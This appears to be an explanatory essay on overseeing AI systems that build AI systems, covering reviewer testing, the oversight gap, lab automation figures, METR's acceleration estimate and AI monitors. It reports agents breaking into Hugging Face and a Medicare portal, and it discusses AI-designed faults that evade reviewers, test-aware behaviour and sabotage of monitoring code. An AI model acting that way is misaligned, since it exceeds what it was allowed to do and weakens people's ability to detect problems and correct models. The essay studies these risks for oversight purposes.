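Defenders of AI review can reply that people don't have to judge each review. People can test the reviewer by planting faults in working code, as OpenAI's contractors did, and counting how many it finds. Whoever plants a fault already knows where it is, so they don't need to be as good as the reviewer at finding faults.

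A reviewer that misses 1% of such faults has about a 5% chance of finding 300 in a row, so one that finds all 300 probably misses fewer than 1%. A team could also use the test to measure how often two reviewers miss the same fault, and choose a pair that rarely do.

Testing AI reviewers on deliberately inserted bugs is useful, and few teams that rely on AI review have a good excuse for not doing it. But the results may not apply to other kinds of bugs. McAleese and colleagues warn that the bugs they inserted were quite different from the mistakes language models naturally make. A test could use natural mistakes instead, but only those that somebody has already found, which are likely to be the easier ones to find. Some faults also arise from many lines that each look harmless. These are hard to plant or even describe, and McAleese and colleagues did not study them.

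As Zietsman points out, a public test can't include faults that depend on a company's private rules. The company could write its own test, but only for rules that someone there has thought to state. When people disagree about what a program should do, as with many of the Django patches, a test can't show whether the reviewer was right.

Another problem with testing reviewers on faults in public code is that the model may have seen the official fix in training. Given only the problem reports, Opus reproduced about two-thirds of the lines in the official Django fixes that it could not have copied from the reports. Remembering the fixes did not make it a better reviewer. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches when it remembered the whole fix and 27% when it remembered only part. The difference might be because the fixes it fully remembered were for harder problems, but a score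 on familiar code could still be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar code.

Two kinds of fault matter most when an AI author is a much better programmer than its overseers. The first is a fault that people would not recognise even if someone pointed it out. People can't use such faults to test an AI reviewer, because they couldn't tell whether its answer was right. The second is a fault that the AI author designs to get past a particular reviewer. People can try to imitate these faults, but if the AI is more skilled than they are, their imitations will be too easy to catch.

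A reviewer might also recognise planted faults and take more care with them than with real ones. Mixing unmarked faults into ordinary work makes them harder to recognise, but a model that gets better at reading code will probably also get better at telling which faults were planted.

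## What does the programming gap mean for AI systems that build AI systems?

When an AI agent breaks a shop's website, people usually find the fault with tools the agent didn't build. Inside an AI company this separation can disappear, because agents write the training code that shapes the next model, the tests that help decide whether to release it, and the software that monitors it afterwards. A fault in any of these can affect how people judge every later model.

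Suppose a company compares two ways of training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still complies with 2% of them under method A and 3% under method B. An AI agent wrote the scoring program, which overlooks harmful answers written in code instead of prose. If two-thirds of B's failures are in code and none of A's are, the program reports 2% for A and 1% for B, and the company picks the worse method. Most of the new model's failures are then ones the program misses, and the model may help write the next scoring program.

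Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a broader version of this danger. The rare misaligned behaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. People might also fail to build the tools needed to detect this.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, defines oversight demand as how much oversight the research process needs, and the oversight gap as the difference between that demand and the oversight people achieve. Oversight capacity, such as expert staff and monitoring tools, closes the gap only if a company uses it. The paper looks at changes in oversight demand rather than its level because people may disagree about how to weigh the benefits of oversight against its drawbacks. It proposes 14 metrics for tracking automation, AI progress and oversight.

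Automation could push the gap either way:

| | How the gap could narrow | How it could widen |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | AI makes fewer errors than people | AI makes more errors, produces more work to review, and raises the stakes of each decision by speeding up progress |
| Capacity | Researchers have more free time, better tools and detailed logs | Results are harder to follow, and companies keep fewer researchers, who know the code less well |
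| Oversight achieved | Companies can monitor agents constantly, which staff would not accept for themselves | People give agents instructions and then don't watch them |

The free time may be less useful than it sounds. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. Engineers at large companies typically spend an eighth of the week on code review. With eight times as much code to review, such an engineer would need the whole week to give each line the same attention as before, leaving no time to direct the agents. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

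An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. That makes it a useful addition to human review, since very good engineers had missed these bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users. The test also covered only bugs that had caused an incident and been traced.

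### What the laboratories report

| Company and date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines of merged code that it can attribute to Claude |
| Google, 2026 | 75% | New code generated by AI |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Over half | Successful agent tasks of 4 to 8 hours that still needed human intervention |

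These are the companies' own figures, which outsiders cannot easily check and which depend heavily on definitions. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said AI wrote 100% of his code, while a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%. Anthropic's leaders have claimed 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier 90% claim and estimated that AI was then writing more like 50% of the code merged across the company.

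The share of code also doesn't show who made the decisions, though the 26% figure comes closer. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that Anthropic rated its research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At level 4, "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude's share at that level was below 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3, "collaborates", or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds Anthropic's cautions that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

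Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median answer was that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that the work itself went about 1.55 times as fast.

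### Engineering without research judgment

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could handle a whole research project. They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the central question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

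Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering with very little technical help, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to run into errors they could not resolve.

The agents' main weakness was judgment. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive tests, and one that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

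Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have also produced stronger models since then. Still, the result shows how uneven an AI system's abilities can be, with engineering skill far ahead of the ability to judge whether the research is any good.

It is less clear how much this weakness holds back AI development. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from incremental work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much leading AI work depends on open-ended research.

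Anthropic also has some evidence that Claude's judgment is improving. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from five months earlier. But these moments were chosen because the human had gone wrong. At 127 moments when the human's next step was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

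People therefore still have something important to contribute. But they rely on test scores and experiment results to decide what to build next, and AI increasingly writes the code that produces those scores and results.

### Twice the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside check so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

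The main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement. The earlier rate may also have been unusually slow.

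METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor, which helps explain the difference between 12 and 2.

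If the estimate is right, models now improve as much during a three-month safety review as they used to in six months. Safety research could speed up too, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests it may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure. In one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, although some safety research needs little computing power.

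In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which a system builds its successor without human help. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident in that conclusion. A doubling achieved mostly by people with AI assistants still seems weak evidence that the people will soon be unnecessary.

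### Weeks before anyone knew

Overseers also have to learn of a problem in time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI identified them as the source on 20 July. It did not learn of unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June until August, more than six weeks later.

Two cases can't establish a typical delay, and people can measure delays only for incidents they discover. Agents can still do a lot during delays like these. Research and engineering agents at Anthropic made more than a billion decisions in August. At that rate, they would make nearly 300 million in nine days and well over a billion in six weeks. If one of them had damaged a test or a monitoring program on the first day, the company might have used the damaged program to judge another model before anyone noticed.

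### Would slowing down help?

Slower development would reduce the amount of new work to oversee and give reviewers time to catch up. In its June post, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause development. Fortune (2026) described the post as urging an industry-wide pause. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by a single company would mainly change which company led.

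Verification is the hardest part of that condition. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. A developer that secretly continued could also gain the lead. An agreement would need to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters. But Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both argued that companies would pace themselves safely. President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about AI's risks "a hoax".

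Companies can pause alone, as OpenAI did with some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. But METR measured Anthropic's acceleration during the same months when Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. That is consistent with his view that coordination is necessary, and it also shows that his call had had little effect by then. Even a successful pause would narrow the oversight gap only if companies used the time to improve oversight instead of preparing a larger training run.

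### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to tell them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Anthropic has promised to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also favours independent evaluators.

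METR's assessment, which was separate from that programme, shows what such access can add. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below double, and it considered a higher figure than double plausible. The company did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, readers of the public version would have had little idea how close the estimate was to doubling.

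Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if faster progress is the danger. But the company under assessment decided what to withhold. A government body with access to the full text could check the evidence without publishing it.

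The number of reviewers also limits oversight. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, at a company running around 30,000 research and engineering agents at any one time. A team of that size can examine trends and question staff, but it can't read much of the code.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear plant operators in Britain have to make such arguments to a regulator. Applied to AI, the idea would require a company to make its case before a large training run, when it would still lose little by stopping.

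Anthropic's February 2026 risk report offers a partial precedent in its argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate AI research. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. Both criticisms look sound given METR's November findings.

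The precedent also shows that a review can lag behind new models. METR reviewed the report as it stood in late April, and neither the report nor the review covered the newer Mythos Preview. A safety case made before training would avoid that delay, but developers would have to forecast the model's abilities from earlier models and smaller experiments. If AI systems wrote the code for those experiments, reviewers would have to examine that code too. Otherwise, the safety case would depend on unreviewed code written by predecessors of the model it is meant to assess.

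### AI monitors for AI researchers

Companies already rely on AI and other software for most of this supervision. According to Raj, an automated monitor at Anthropic checks every action by agents on the company's most-used internal platform before they carry it out, usually within seconds. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

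According to Business Today, one or two transcripts in every thousand are flagged. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so this process sends people only about one in every million or two. The approach is reasonable if the monitors choose well, because no company could hire enough people to read everything. But it makes the quality of human oversight depend almost entirely on how the software ranks the cases.

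The low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what it should stop. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may also miss the same problems they do. Claude's success in retraining small models to behave better shows that AI can help with safety work, but that study covered only failures people already knew how to measure.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a more direct test. Experimenters would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate results in a sealed copy of the company's research environment, then count how often the usual safeguards caught it. This would give a detection rate, though such tests are expensive and a model sabotaging on instruction may behave differently from one acting on its own. The company could repeat the test whenever an agent changed the monitoring code, with people writing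 and keeping the record of what was sabotaged.
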